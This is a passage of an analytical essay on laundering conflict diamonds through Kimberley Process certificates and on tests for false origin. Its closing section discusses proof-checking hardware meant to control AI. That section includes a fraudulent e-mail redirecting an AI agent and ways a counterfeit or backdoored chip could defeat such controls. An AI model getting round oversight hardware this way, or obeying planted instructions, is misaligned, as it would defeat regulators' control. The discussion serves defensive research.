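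The diggers kept working, and smugglers took over much of the trade. Beevor cites estimates that they moved $183 million to $240 million worth of diamonds out of the country from 2016 to 2020, or some $37 million to $48 million a year. Experts told Beevor that before the embargo, smuggling had accounted for perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the stones, or even less.

Later estimates of the smuggled share are much higher. Rough & Polished's *Failed embargo, new crises* (2025) gives up to 95 per cent for the embargo years. This is plausible for 2016, when it would imply a total output of about 213,000 carats. The UN's *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2745 (2024)* (2025) cites sources, including government officials, who thought as much as 90 per cent of the gold and diamonds still left the country illegally in 2024. For diamonds alone that is probably too high. Official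 exports by mid-December were 112,807 carats, so a 90 per cent share would imply a total output of about 1.1 million carats, three times the official figure for 2012. If output had returned to the 2012 level, smugglers would have taken about 70 per cent.

The legal trade had depended on credit, and the war and the embargo destroyed much of that credit. A digger may work for four months without finding a diamond, so someone has to pay for food and equipment in the meantime. Before 2013, well-connected buying houses and Muslim traders mostly paid these costs, but many of the traders fled to Cameroon to escape Christian militias. The embargo then cut demand for the stones and left the remaining financiers with less to invest. Smugglers who bought directly from the diggers could pay more for each stone because they had not paid for the search.

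Legal exporting remained unattractive even after the KP reopened part of the west. Parcels had to go to Bangui, where they could wait one to three months for inspection while the exporter's money was tied up in them. From 2019, inspectors checked photographs after export instead. A former member of the UN panel on the CAR told Beevor that many of the richest mining areas were minutes from a border but hours or days from Bangui, and would normally have advised the government to open export offices in the border towns. In the model's terms, the legal route had a high c. Beevor also quotes a former panel member as saying that most illicit sellers took 10 to 20 per cent of their stones to the official office and sold the rest across the border. A small legal export gives a trader papers to show an inspector.

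IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic* (June 2025), based on interviews with miners, traders, officials, campaigners and foreign experts, found that the embargo often harmed miners more than armed groups. According to Rough & Polished's account of the study, this was partly because traders charged a "risk premium" for handling embargoed stones, so many diggers sold them for a fraction of their value. The account also says that mining even increased in Sam-Ouandja, in the east, as armed groups tried to make up for lost income.

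The discount is also the best evidence that the embargo had some effect on rebels, since they collect less tax on a stone that sells for less. But the diggers bore most of the discount. If buyers pay $20 less for a stone because of the embargo, and an armed group takes a tenth of what the mine earns (the upper end of the range one of Beevor's sources gave), the group loses $2 and the diggers and their backers lose $18. The group can also raise its rate or tax something else. Many armed groups in the CAR earn their money at roadblocks, where drivers have to pay regardless of what they are carrying.

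From 2016 onwards many diggers turned to gold, which was not under embargo. Gold mining requires less credit, because a miner who finds a seam can follow it and spend the proceeds in the nearest shop. Armed groups also relied increasingly on gold for income. IPIS accepts that they earned less from diamonds by the end of the embargo, but attributes this mainly to the move to gold and to a counteroffensive in which Russian Wagner Group mercenaries fought for the government. The UN Panel of Experts also attributes the groups' loss of mining areas to military operations since 2021. Neither identifies the embargo as the main cause, although it may have hastened the move to gold.

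Relaxing the embargo had some clearer benefits. In Boda, one of the western areas the KP reopened, the return of legal trade arguably helped calm the conflict, and Muslim miners came back to work alongside Christians. But investors remained wary of a country still partly under embargo, and miners said production in the reopened areas never fully recovered.

### How the embargo ended

The KP lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024, at its annual meeting in Dubai. Russia had first put lifting them on the agenda when it chaired the KP in 2020 and 2021. The chair in 2024 was bin Sulayem, representing the United Arab Emirates, which had been receiving most of the CAR's official exports. According to IPIS, he visited the CAR in February on his own initiative to show that a review mission was feasible. The KP had announced such a mission in 2019 but postponed it for security reasons.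 The review team went for a week in September.

A South African delegate at the meeting blew a vuvuzela and most of the room stood and cheered, according to sources cited in JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. IPIS, a member of the KP's civil society coalition, says the debate was largely political and paid little attention to UN and NGO reports of insecurity at the mines.

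Those reports were still current. The UN panel found that armed groups or continuing military operations were keeping the government's anti-fraud police from operating in seven artisanal mining areas where they officially had units. One of these areas was Bria, whose stones had led the UN to sanction Badica. In the same week as the KP's decision, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative suspended the CAR for failing to meet its standards for openness about mining revenue.

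Bin Sulayem defends the decision on the grounds that "monitored, legal trade" is better than smuggling, and says it was conditional on an action plan whose progress others could verify. The harm the embargo did to diggers is a sound argument for legal trade. The claim that the decision was conditional is harder to support, because IPIS describes the reopening as immediate and unconditional, apart from a duty to report progress at two meetings in 2025.

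An early test went badly in January 2025, when a 177-carat rough diamond disappeared. It was one of the largest ever found in the country, and the authorities had displayed it as a symbol of recovery. Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan (2025) report in *Captured Riches* that a licensed South African trader had agreed to pay $5 million for it, but that the deal collapsed after Wagner's leader in the country intervened. Their sources found no record of a legal export.

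Other countries' diamonds can now also be laundered through the CAR. IPIS points out that Russia could in theory send its sanctioned diamonds there and export them with genuine CAR certificates. A sudden rise in exports would normally arouse suspicion, as it did in the Republic of Congo, but the CAR's legal exports are expected to rise now that all its mines may sell. There is no evidence so far that anyone has laundered diamonds this way.

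### How much credit the scheme deserves

Defenders of the KP rely heavily on one statistic, the fall in conflict diamonds' share of the world market. Bin Sulayem writes that the share was an estimated 4 to 15 per cent before the scheme and is now consistently below 1 per cent, but he does not say who made the estimates. The KP's civil society coalition gave 15 per cent as an upper limit for the 1990s. Beevor, citing journal articles by Tim Hughes and Andrew Winetroub, reports a fall from 4 to 1 per cent, which industry sources and others credit to the KP. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance* (2025) says only that the share is "allegedly" below 1 per cent. Smugglers try to hide these stones, and neither bin Sulayem nor Beevor explains how anyone counted them.

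The figure for today is nonetheless believable on the KP's own definition. In 2016, Obale called the CAR the only remaining source of conflict diamonds. Even if all the diamonds smuggled out of the CAR, worth $48 million a year, had funded a rebellion, they would make up 1 per cent of world output by value only if that output were worth $4.8 billion or less. It was already worth considerably more in the 1990s.

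The claim that the KP caused most of the fall is much less believable. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone were already over when the scheme began, and the rebels there had sold diamonds worth at least 3 per cent of world output. If conflict diamonds had made up 4 per cent of the market, peace alone would account for nearly all of the decline. The KP could account for more of the decline if the 15 per cent figure is right, but much of the difference would have to come from countries such as the DRC, where the warring parties were also making peace by the time the scheme began.

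The KP's definition of conflict diamonds lowers their reported share further. It did not cover Marange's diamonds, and it does not cover Russia's. Since November 2024 the KP has not designated any diamonds as conflict diamonds, so the share is zero by its own count, although the UN panel reported that smuggled gold and diamonds still funded violence in the CAR.

Bin Sulayem replies that the KP's founders gave it a single purpose, to stop diamonds from paying for rebellions like those in Sierra Leone and Angola, and that critics blame it for failing at tasks it was never given. He also notes that companies can add their own checks to the government certificate. Some observers whom Beevor cites think the KP is part of the reason later rebels have depended less on diamonds. The discount on the CAR's stones supports a modest version of this claim, because laundering costs money and rebels who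 have to sell through launderers earn less than UNITA did when its stones could leave Luanda with official papers. The KP has probably made rebels' diamonds less profitable, but the case that certification brought a fall from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent is weak.

### The dispute over the definition

The KP's definition of conflict diamonds was awkward from the first year. It refers to rebels who fight "legitimate governments", but the core document defines neither rebels nor legitimacy. In March 2003 François Bozizé, whose fighters had exploited diamonds during their rebellion, seized power in the CAR. Because he was now president, his diamonds no longer counted as conflict diamonds under the definition. The KP suspended the country for two months and readmitted it in June, after Bozizé promised to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports.

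Most reform proposals would extend the definition of conflict diamonds to cover violence by governments. Producing countries fear that a broader definition would put their exports at risk, and Russia's war in Ukraine has made agreement harder. In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed new wording that the World Diamond Council said had attracted broad support. Members failed to agree on it in Dubai that November, and the civil society coalition said the vetoes came from all sides.

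Kimberley Process members met again in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. At the opening, Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, asked them for "a decision on two words" instead of another three years of negotiation. IDEX Online reports that the meeting ended without a decision, and that VanderLinden did not name the participants who had prevented it. According to the civil society coalition, members could not even agree whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds were helping to finance Russia's war. IANS reports that the four decisions they did adopt covered the secretariat's funding for 2027 to 2029, its budget for 2027, arrangements for when there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia as the next vice-chair.

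Bin Sulayem regards the narrow definition as a problem with the KP's political mandate rather than its design. The CAR is a difficult case for this view because armed groups there still profited from diamonds in ways that, according to IPIS, clearly met the existing definition, and the members lifted the embargo anyway. A broader definition would not have supplied the missing inspectors or made a government more willing to vote against its allies. It would also exclude more sources, which would give more sellers a reason to look for a country with weak controls to export through.

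The World Diamond Council now intends to ask Ghana to reopen the question when it takes the chair in 2027.

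## How false origin is detected, and the limits of each test

To detect a false origin on a genuine certificate, an investigator needs evidence that the seller did not supply, such as an estimate of what the mines can produce, another country's records, or a test of the goods.

### Mass balance

A mass balance compares what left a country with what the country could have had to sell:

unexplained quantity = exports − (production + imports + stock drawn down)

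A result well above zero means that goods came in without papers or that someone miscounted. Anyone with the four totals can run the test remotely. It worked for the Republic of Congo because the country exported about a hundred times what its mines produced. In most cases the gap is smaller, and the result depends on how accurately production is known.

For diamonds dug by hand, geologists have to estimate it. Chirico, Malpeli and colleagues (2012), in *Alluvial Diamond Resource Potential and Production Capacity Assessment of Guinea*, did so for a country whose reported output had jumped from 473,862 carats in 2006 to 1,018,723 in 2007 and 3,098,490 in 2008. They combined old geological records, satellite images and visits to mining sites in this formula:

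capacity = (gravel dug per person per day × carats per cubic metre × days worked per year × number of diggers) + company output

The estimate for Kérouané, the most productive region, was based on 47,468 diggers each working 0.14 cubic metres of gravel a day for 239 days a year, with 0.2 carats in each cubic metre. That gives about 317,700 carats a year, and company mines added another 100,000. The estimate for the whole country was about 600,000 carats a year, with a likely error of 20 per cent either way (480,000 to 720,000).

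The 2008 figure is more than four times the top of that range, so most of those carats were either foreign or fictitious. The geologists' estimate confirmed in 2012 a suspicion that was already four years old. KP members had acted on it in November 2009, asking Guinea to rebuild its controls and stop exports of suspicious origin. By 2011, reported output had fallen to 303,785 carats.

Comparing a country's diamond exports with geologists' estimates of its output cannot reveal foreign stones if the total stays within the estimate's plausible range. Suppose the estimate is one million carats, give or take 20 per cent. Even if the central figure is exactly right, a launderer can add 200,000 foreign carats before exports leave that range, which is more than the 118,044 carats that the Central African Republic (CAR) officially exported in 2022. If the mines yield only 800,000 carats, the launderer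 can add 400,000. For Guinea, Chirico and colleagues describe their estimate as attainable only under the best conditions. In a poor year such as 2011, smugglers could have added more than 400,000 carats before the total passed 720,000.

The 20 per cent figure is a judgement. Two ways of counting Guinea's diggers gave 95,000 and 110,000, and errors in the other factors compound any error in this count. If the figures for gravel, grade and diggers were each 10 per cent too low, true output from hand digging would be about a third higher than the estimate.

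Governments' own production figures are often worse. IPIS points out in a presentation that most countries let producers declare their own output, which makes the published world total questionable. Officials in Guyana, Tanzania and Sierra Leone probably filled in production from the export papers, as those in Ghana appeared to do before them. The Kimberley Process' *Global Summary* for 2025 lists production of 37,330.39 carats for Guyana and 374,105.26 for Tanzania, and it lists the same quantities, with the same values to the cent, as the two countries' exports. Sierra Leone's output exceeds its exports by 23.53 carats, exactly what it exported in the third quarter, so a clerk seems to have counted that quarter in both halves of the year. When officials copy production from exports, the balance between the two comes to zero no matter what the exporters ship.

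Ordinary reporting mistakes can be far larger than any smuggling. In May 2025 the Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* for 2024 credited Botswana with 28.2 million carats, but the Kimberley Process' *Botswana* page now gives 18.1 million. This correction of 10.1 million carats accounts for the whole difference between the first world total of 118.0 million and the 107.9 million in Natural Resources Canada's *Diamond facts*, and is 85 times the Central African Republic's exports in 2022. Overstated production also helps launderers, because it raises no alarm and lets them add foreign stones to a country's exports without exceeding its reported output.

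Stocks are another difficulty because the KP's published tables have no column for them, so an analyst can only infer them from other years. The table below leaves stocks out of the formula and gives quantities in millions of carats.

| Country and year | Production | Imports | Exports | Exports minus production and imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola, 2024 | 14.03 | 0 | 10.15 | −3.88 |
| Angola, 2025 | 15.20 | 0 | 17.06 | +1.86 |
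| Zimbabwe, 2024 | 5.29 | 0 | 7.77 | +2.48 |
| Zimbabwe, 2025 | 4.21 | 0 | 4.61 | +0.40 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2024 | 0 | 83.07 | 85.68 | +2.61 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2025 | 0 | 91.16 | 89.64 | −1.52 |

Angola's excess in 2025 is harmless, since it had kept back twice as much the year before. Zimbabwe's excess is harder to explain. If its figures are right, it sold 2.9 million carats from stock in two years, more than half of what it mined in 2024. Cameroon's quantities are too small for the table, but in 2024 it exported 18,003 carats while producing only 11,220 and importing none. This may be because its traders habitually hold stones back, or because of the faulty records described earlier.

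For a trading centre as large as the United Arab Emirates, the balance of diamond imports and exports can neither establish laundering nor rule it out. The country has no diamond mines, yet the Kimberley Process' *United Arab Emirates* page shows exports above imports in every year from 2021 to 2024, by 9.7 million carats in all. In 2020 alone, however, dealers there imported 6.1 million carats more than they exported. From 2004 to 2024, exports exceeded imports by 2.1 million carats, or about 0.16 per cent of imports. Stones already in Dubai before 2004 could account for the difference, and so could clerical errors (the 2020 entry has the same number for carats exported and dollars earned). But the difference is also 18 times the Central African Republic's exports in 2022.

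Export statistics are more useful for detecting false origin where the quantities are small. The International Peace Information Service (IPIS) had warned that Russia could in theory send diamonds through the Central African Republic (CAR) once the embargo on CAR diamonds ended in November 2024. The CAR's exports fell from 112,807 carats in 2024 to 71,755 in 2025, so the official figures show no sign of a new inflow.

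### Two sets of records

Every export is some other country's import, so an analyst can check one country's records against another's. Across the whole scheme the two sides should nearly cancel out. The gaps in the first release for 2024 and in the Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* (2026) for 2025 were:

| Exports minus imports, all participants | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Carats | −2,519,034 | +471,466 |
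| Value | −$781 million | −$325 million |
| Certificates | +470 | +114 |

Export and import totals differ partly because a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January. Importers may also add freight and insurance to the value. It is less clear why importers in 2024 recorded more carats but fewer certificates than exporters did. Some offices did not count certificates. South Korea, for instance, reported importing 41,979 carats that year and receiving no certificates. The gaps in carats are below 1 per cent of the trade, but even the smaller one, for 2025, is four times the Central African Republic's exports in 2022.

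Agreement between the import and export records proves little about origin, because the importing office copies the origin from the exporter's certificate. Comparing the records can expose a shipment that one side never declared, a forged certificate or trade with a country outside the scheme, but not a false origin on a genuine certificate. Reconciling the tags on sacks of ore has the same limit, as the surplus tags at Nzibira showed.

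Records from outside the scheme can reveal more because nobody copied them from the certificates. Kaieteur News (2025) pointed out that Guyana reported diamond exports of $6.69 million to the KP for 2024, while its central bank recorded export earnings of $12 million. The quantities are close, with 53,497 carats exported according to the KP and 55,971 carats produced according to the bank. The two records therefore differ in price, at roughly $125 a carat against $220. Exporters may have undervalued their stones, or the two offices may value them differently. An auditor could find out which by comparing a sample of export declarations with the payments that reached the exporters' banks.

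### Value per carat

An unusual price can reveal a single parcel's false origin, and a country's average price can reveal laundering on a larger scale. In 2025 the CAR's exports averaged $110 a carat, Cameroon's $16 and those of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) $7.

Suppose that smugglers obtained papers in Cameroon for 100,000 carats of CAR stones and declared their real value of $110 a carat. Cameroon's average would rise from $16 to $98 a carat, and anyone who followed the figures would notice. With papers from the DRC, the same stones would raise the average only from $7.32 to $8.41, which is within the range of the DRC's quarterly averages in 2025 ($4.67 to $8.91). The effect is smaller because the DRC produces so many cheap stones. An officer who opened the parcel might still wonder why Congolese stones were worth $110 a carat.

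A launderer can also defeat the test by declaring a lower price. Declaring the smuggled stones at $16 a carat would leave Cameroon's average unchanged and avoid most of the export tax. The stones would then be detectable from the export quantity, which would be nearly eight times the country's actual exports.

One test for trading centres compares the average value of diamonds on arrival and departure. According to the import table in the Kimberley Process' *Global Summary*, diamonds entered the United Arab Emirates in 2025 at an average of $78.49 a carat. They left at $103.56, or 32 per cent more. Dealers there exported 1.5 million fewer carats than they imported, but declared a total value $2.1 billion higher. In the European Union, where dealers also sort and resell diamonds, the average fell slightly, from $111.80 to $106.97.

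The comparison is suggestive, but it somewhat overstates the case against Dubai. The stones that stayed in the EU were worth about $193 a carat, presumably because cutters in Antwerp kept some of the best, which lowered the average value of the rest. Undervaluation by African exporters, which IMPACT alleges, would explain the rise in the Emirates, but sorting and dealers' margins would also raise the average. The totals do not show how much each contributed.

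### The footprint of a mining region

Unlike prices, which are declared, the stones can be examined directly. As Beevor explains, experts know roughly what mix of sizes, colours and clarity to expect in parcels from a given region, and call this mix the region's footprint. A parcel that departs from it warrants closer inspection. Guyana's mining authority used the same reasoning when it held the Battle Green parcel for containing too many large stones.

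Stones missing from the footprint can also suggest smuggling. IPIS recalls that after Sierra Leone put a 15 per cent tax on exceptionally large stones, known in the trade as "specials", they soon disappeared from legal exports, although diggers were presumably still finding them.

The most ambitious use of footprints began in 2019 in the Central African Republic, where the Kimberley Process then allowed exports from the west but not from the east. Buyers took diamonds to the local government office, which sealed them in bags for transport to Bangui. After a parcel had left the country, the authorities sent photographs and paperwork to the Kimberley Process's monitoring team, which judged whether the diamonds looked like those from the west.

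A former member of that team told Beevor that this was extremely ineffective. The pictures were often too poor to judge and often arrived several months late, after buyers abroad had dispersed the stones. The team also suspected that smugglers knew the criteria and assembled their parcels to match. A buyer could mix eastern stones with western ones before the local office closed the bag. The former member called the arrangement a political compromise, meant to keep some restriction in place without opening "the front door" to rebel diamonds. It was no longer needed after the KP lifted the embargo.

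Better cameras would have helped only to a limited extent, because a footprint is a statistical pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of western stones and 4 per cent of eastern stones weigh more than two carats. A western parcel of 5,000 stones should contain about 100 such stones, give or take 10, so an eastern parcel of the same size, with about 200, would stand out. In parcels of 100 stones, the expected numbers are two and four, and chance alone often produces that difference. If a smuggler replaces a tenth of the large western parcel with eastern stones, the expected number rises only from 100 to 110, which is within the normal variation. The method can therefore detect a whole parcel from the wrong place but can miss a small share of foreign stones mixed into every parcel.

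### Chemical fingerprints of ore

The German geological survey, BGR, has worked since 2006 on an "analytical fingerprint" for the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten. According to BGR's *AFP Method*, the fingerprint includes the chemical composition of the ore minerals, their geological age, and the mix of minerals in the concentrate. The laboratory compares a sample from the shipment with reference samples that geologists collected earlier at the declared mine, then judges whether the declared origin is plausible. If it is not, the test may not show where the ore came from.

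Age alone can rule out some claims of origin. *Fingerprinting of conflict minerals* reports that uranium–lead dating assigns African coltan to one of five age groups, ranging from more than 2.5 billion years old to less than 300 million. But dating is little help with coltan smuggled from Rubaya to Rwanda. *Geochemical Fingerprinting of Conflict Minerals Using Handheld XRF* (Somarin, 2019) describes a single belt of rock that runs through the eastern DRC, Rwanda, Burundi and Uganda, and dates its coltan-bearing veins to about 960 million years ago. Congolese and Rwandan ore from that belt would fall into the same age group, so laboratories have to rely on finer differences in chemistry and mineral content.

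BGR's *Coltan fingerprint* describes a database of 25,000 data sets from more than 200 deposits. BGR's scientists used it to trace test samples to individual deposits and to recognise mixtures from two sources. The origin of those samples was already known, however, and a trader's load may contain ore from several mines, including some that nobody has sampled.

Published error rates are scarcer than such successes. Gäbler, Schink and Gawronski (2020), in *Data Evaluation for Cassiterite and Coltan Fingerprinting*, tested ways of deciding when a sample differs too much from the references. One uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For each element, the analyst plots the concentrations in individual grains as two cumulative curves, one for the sample and one for a reference, and measures the widest gap between them. This distance ranges from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves with no overlap.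 A sample fails if its distance from the references exceeds a cut-off.

In a trial with seven related samples of tin ore, Gäbler and colleagues left out each sample in turn and set the cut-off from the distances among the other six. With a cut-off two standard deviations above the average distance, 4 of the 42 comparisons (nearly 10 per cent) wrongly rejected the left-out sample, while with three standard deviations none did. The looser cut-off wrongly rejects less local ore but lets more foreign ore through. Catching launderers depends on how often foreign ore passes as local, which in turn depends on how similar the foreign deposit is. Seven samples are too few for a firm estimate of either error.

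Laboratory work of this kind is also slow and expensive, and Somarin tried a cheaper instrument, a handheld X-ray analyser that takes about two minutes per reading, on just over a hundred ore samples from the DRC. Of these, 49 were coltan from 11 places. The readings separated all the sampled regions for tin and tungsten ore, but only some of them for coltan. Each place supplied only three to six coltan samples, and all the places were in Katanga, in the south of the country. The results therefore give little evidence on whether the analyser can tell Rubaya's coltan from Rwanda's.

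BGR's *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint* calls the method an optional tool for audits that is unsuited to checking every shipment and does not replace tags. It is meant for use between the mine and the exporter, before anyone blends the ore into a uniform container load. By 2018 geologists were collecting reference samples in Rwanda, the DRC and Burundi, and a laboratory in Dar es Salaam could analyse shipments. Mines that want regional certification must give the geologists access or risk a yellow rating. But the test is run only when somebody requests it, so it is unsurprising that these arrangements did not prevent the smuggling of 2024 and 2025.

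Occasional tests can still deter a regular smuggler. Suppose auditors sample one load in twenty and the laboratory recognises foreign ore nine times out of ten. A single smuggled load then has a 4.5 per cent chance of being detected, which would deter few smugglers. Over twenty smuggled loads, the chance of at least one detection is about 60 per cent. This assumes that the auditors choose the loads at random and take the samples themselves, since a trader who supplies the sample can pass by handing over ore from the approved mine.

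Diamonds are less promising for chemical testing because they are almost pure carbon, which leaves little else to measure, and because one river may carry stones from several sources across a border. Dalpé and colleagues applied a laser technique like BGR's to rough diamonds in 2010, in a paper that Gäbler and colleagues cite. Its title includes the question "a case of source discrimination?" Even a reliable test would have to examine stones one by one, because those in a mixed parcel do not all share the same chemistry.

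### Stone-by-stone records and the first entry

Another approach is to track each stone individually from the start. A scanner records a rough diamond's shape, weight and internal flaws, and the owner enters these details in a shared ledger with the mine's name. Each later owner rescans the stone, checks that it matches, and adds an entry. If a dealer swaps the stone, the next scan does not match. Every stone also keeps its own history when parcels are mixed, which a KP certificate for a mixed parcel cannot provide.

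In a blockchain, a common form of such a ledger, many parties hold copies, and each block of entries includes a short code calculated from the previous block. If someone, such as a corrupt official, changes an old entry, that block's code no longer matches the one stored in the next block, and the other copies expose the change.

The official who makes the first entry has no such difficulty. If a trader in Kentzou buys a diamond from the CAR and registers it as Cameroonian, the scan is accurate, the codes are correct and all the copies agree. The ledger then protects the false origin just as it would a true one, and there is no earlier entry to check it against. The buyers in the CAR who could mix stones before the local office sealed the bags had the same opportunity. To prevent this, someone independent has to watch the stone come out of the ground, or at least make the first scan so close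 to the mine that smuggling a foreign stone there is hardly worthwhile.

A ledger would still strengthen some of the other tests. An analyst could compare the total registered to one mine with what the diggers there could produce, instead of relying on a national total. A launderer with 10,000 carats to hide would then have to spread them over many mines.

In November 2024 the Kimberley Process announced a proof of concept for replacing paper certificates with blockchain-based ones, which it said would help verify origins and prevent forgeries. But forgery is probably a minor route for laundering, and a digital certificate would still describe a whole parcel. In 2025 the average certificate covered more than 8,600 carats, and three certificates left the Emirates for every one that arrived. Unless the ledger tracks each stone, the record of a parcel's history ends when a dealer sorts it.

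Recording every newly mined diamond would be a huge task. The world mined 98.8 million carats in 2025, which would be nearly 500 million stones if the average stone weighed a fifth of a carat. Many would be worth less than the cost of scanning them. Governments were far from doing this by 2026. The KP's project covered certificates rather than stones, and the EU still left digital tracing optional.

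### Four models of chain of custody

A buyer also needs to know what the seller's records are meant to guarantee. Certification schemes for many goods use one of four models, which differ in which materials a firm may mix.

| Model | What a firm may mix | What the buyer of certified goods receives |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Nothing from any other source | Goods from one named source |
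| Segregated | Goods from different accepted sources | Goods from accepted sources, but not from a particular one |
| Mass balance | Accepted goods with any others, if certified sales do not exceed certified purchases | Goods that may come partly or wholly from other sources |
| Book and claim | Anything, because certificates trade separately from goods | Any goods, plus a certificate that someone produced the same amount acceptably |

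The mass-balance model shares its name with the test at the start of this section because both compare quantities, but the model permits the uncertified goods that the test is used to find. The refiner in the earlier example melts 60 kilograms of gold from a licensed mine with 40 kilograms from a militia's pit. Under a mass-balance model, the refiner may sell 60 kilograms of the mixture as certified, even though it contains 24 kilograms of militia gold. Under book and claim, the licensed mine could sell its certificates to a jeweller whose gold came entirely from the militia.

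These two models allow laundering by design if the aim is to keep an excluded source out of the market. They work well enough for other aims. Someone who buys renewable electricity certificates wants to pay for more wind power and does not mind which power station supplied their electricity. But a ban on rebels' gold fails if the rebels can still sell it.

Identity preservation and segregation forbid such mixing, so a launderer has to lie. The lie is easier to investigate under identity preservation, which records a specific source that an inspector can visit. Segregation is cheaper and gives traders more freedom, but one dishonest supplier can contaminate the whole stock, and nobody may be able to tell which supplier was responsible.

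Under its rules, the Kimberley Process is a segregated system, in which a parcel may mix certified stones from several countries but may not include uncertified ones. But if officials in a trading centre check only total weights, it can work much like the mass-balance model, because a dealer can sell certified stones off the books and export the same weight of smuggled ones in their place.

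## What a certificate on a proof-checking device would vouch for

### The 2023 proposal

A reader can check a mathematical proof without trusting the person who wrote it. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes controlling powerful AI on the same principle. Important computers would run only programs that come with a proof that they obey agreed rules, so nobody would have to trust whoever wrote the program, even if an AI wrote it.

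The starting point for proof-checking devices is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. The supplier of a program attaches a machine-checkable proof that the program meets a stated specification, for instance that it never accesses another program's memory. The recipient's computer checks the proof against the program before running it. The program can arrive by any route, because if someone alters it, either the check fails or the altered program also meets the specification.

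Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but checking one is quick. In *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3*, Isenberg and Wehrheim (2014) timed both steps for circuits that a customer loads onto a reconfigurable chip. For a 128-bit multiplier, their software took 73,910 seconds (more than 20 hours) to generate a proof and 0.17 seconds to check it. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the search for proofs to AI. People would need to understand only the specification and the checker, and a checker for the mathematical language Metamath takes about 300 lines of code.

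Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from programs to physical actions. Their "provable contract" is secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. It could control a drone, a DNA synthesiser or a GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs most AI. A GPU controlled this way would refuse to run any program that lacked a valid proof. It could also require a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens, so that a regulator could stop the chip by no longer issuing them.

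Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to guaranteed control of advanced AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find it. This argument concerns a mathematical description of the hardware and does not show whether the chip in the data centre matches that description. They list a rigorous framework for physical hardware among the problems still to solve.

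### Progress since 2023

Progress has been much faster on the software than on the hardware. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The higher figure probably counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives 96.8 per cent for seven models together on 782 tasks, and 89.2 per cent for the best single model. Writing a program and its proof together was harder. According to Tegmark, AI managed this for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. These results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

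Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe in detail how a provable contract could govern an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone with tools such as e-mail and payment services. The agent runs inside a sealed software environment, the Airlock, and must attach a proof to every action it requests. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract with a budget of €2,000, a minimum hotel rating of 7 out of 10 and a rule that the family's passport may go only to the consulate. When a fraudulent e-mail tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent can't prove that this obeys the contract, so the Airlock blocks the request without having to detect the fraud. Ciliberto and his co-authors prove in Lean that the contract's rules hold however the agent behaves, provided that the Airlock and the services it uses work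 as described. They leave tests of practical performance to later work.

Proof-checking hardware is mostly still at the proposal stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions pass. The guarantee processor could report on the AI chip's work or block work that breaks the rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret key the device uses to sign its reports. An earlier memo on the same idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that a very high standard of physical security could take several years.

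Some of the components already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip with a protected area that shields code and data even from the machine's owner and can report what it is running. But the chip doesn't require a proof before it runs a program, and according to the same paper, such protected areas need further research before they are ready to enforce regulations or treaties.

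### What the proof leaves to the certificate

A device certificate is a signed statement that a particular piece of hardware was built to an approved design and holds a particular secret key. It is easy to confuse with a proof, since both are data that a computer can check in a fraction of a second. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, explains the difference for the actions of AI agents, with a slogan that begins "do not trust an action because of its origin". A signature shows that the sender of a message knew a certain key, while a proof shows that the action itself meets a stated condition.

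This is good advice for software, because anyone who receives a program and its proof can repeat the check. But a regulator who wants to know whether a foreign data centre's chips really refuse unproved programs needs two claims to be true:

- The design meets the specification.
- The chip in the data centre was built to that design.

The regulator can settle the first claim at home with the design files, the proof and a proof checker. The second claim is about an object on another continent. No proof about the design can establish it, because every theorem about the design remains true whatever the factory makes. A counterfeiter can download the published proof and supply it with a chip that doesn't follow its rules. Querying the chip doesn't help either, because a counterfeit can be programmed to reply that it checks every proof. The regulator therefore has to rely on a statement from whoever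 made or inspected the chip, and the certificate records that statement.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that the hardware itself could be compromised. They mention an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip, and a rarely used instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door. Their remedy is "provably protected manufacturing and provenance after manufacture". So their scheme, which is meant to remove the need to trust a program's origin, still depends on knowing where the hardware came from.

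In principle an inspector could take a chip apart, scan its circuit layout and compare the scan with the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this comparison among the problems researchers still have to solve. Even if the comparison worked perfectly, the inspection would destroy the chip, and the inspector would have to assume that the other chips from the same factory were like it.

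Some uses of proof need no certificate. Omohundro points out in *Regulating AGI* that an untrusted AI on an untrusted computer can supply an answer with a proof that it is correct, and the customer can check the proof on another machine. That machine must still be secure, but the customer can choose it. The certificate matters when the check has to happen on hardware that someone else controls, as it usually would if a government wanted to restrict what other people's chips can do.

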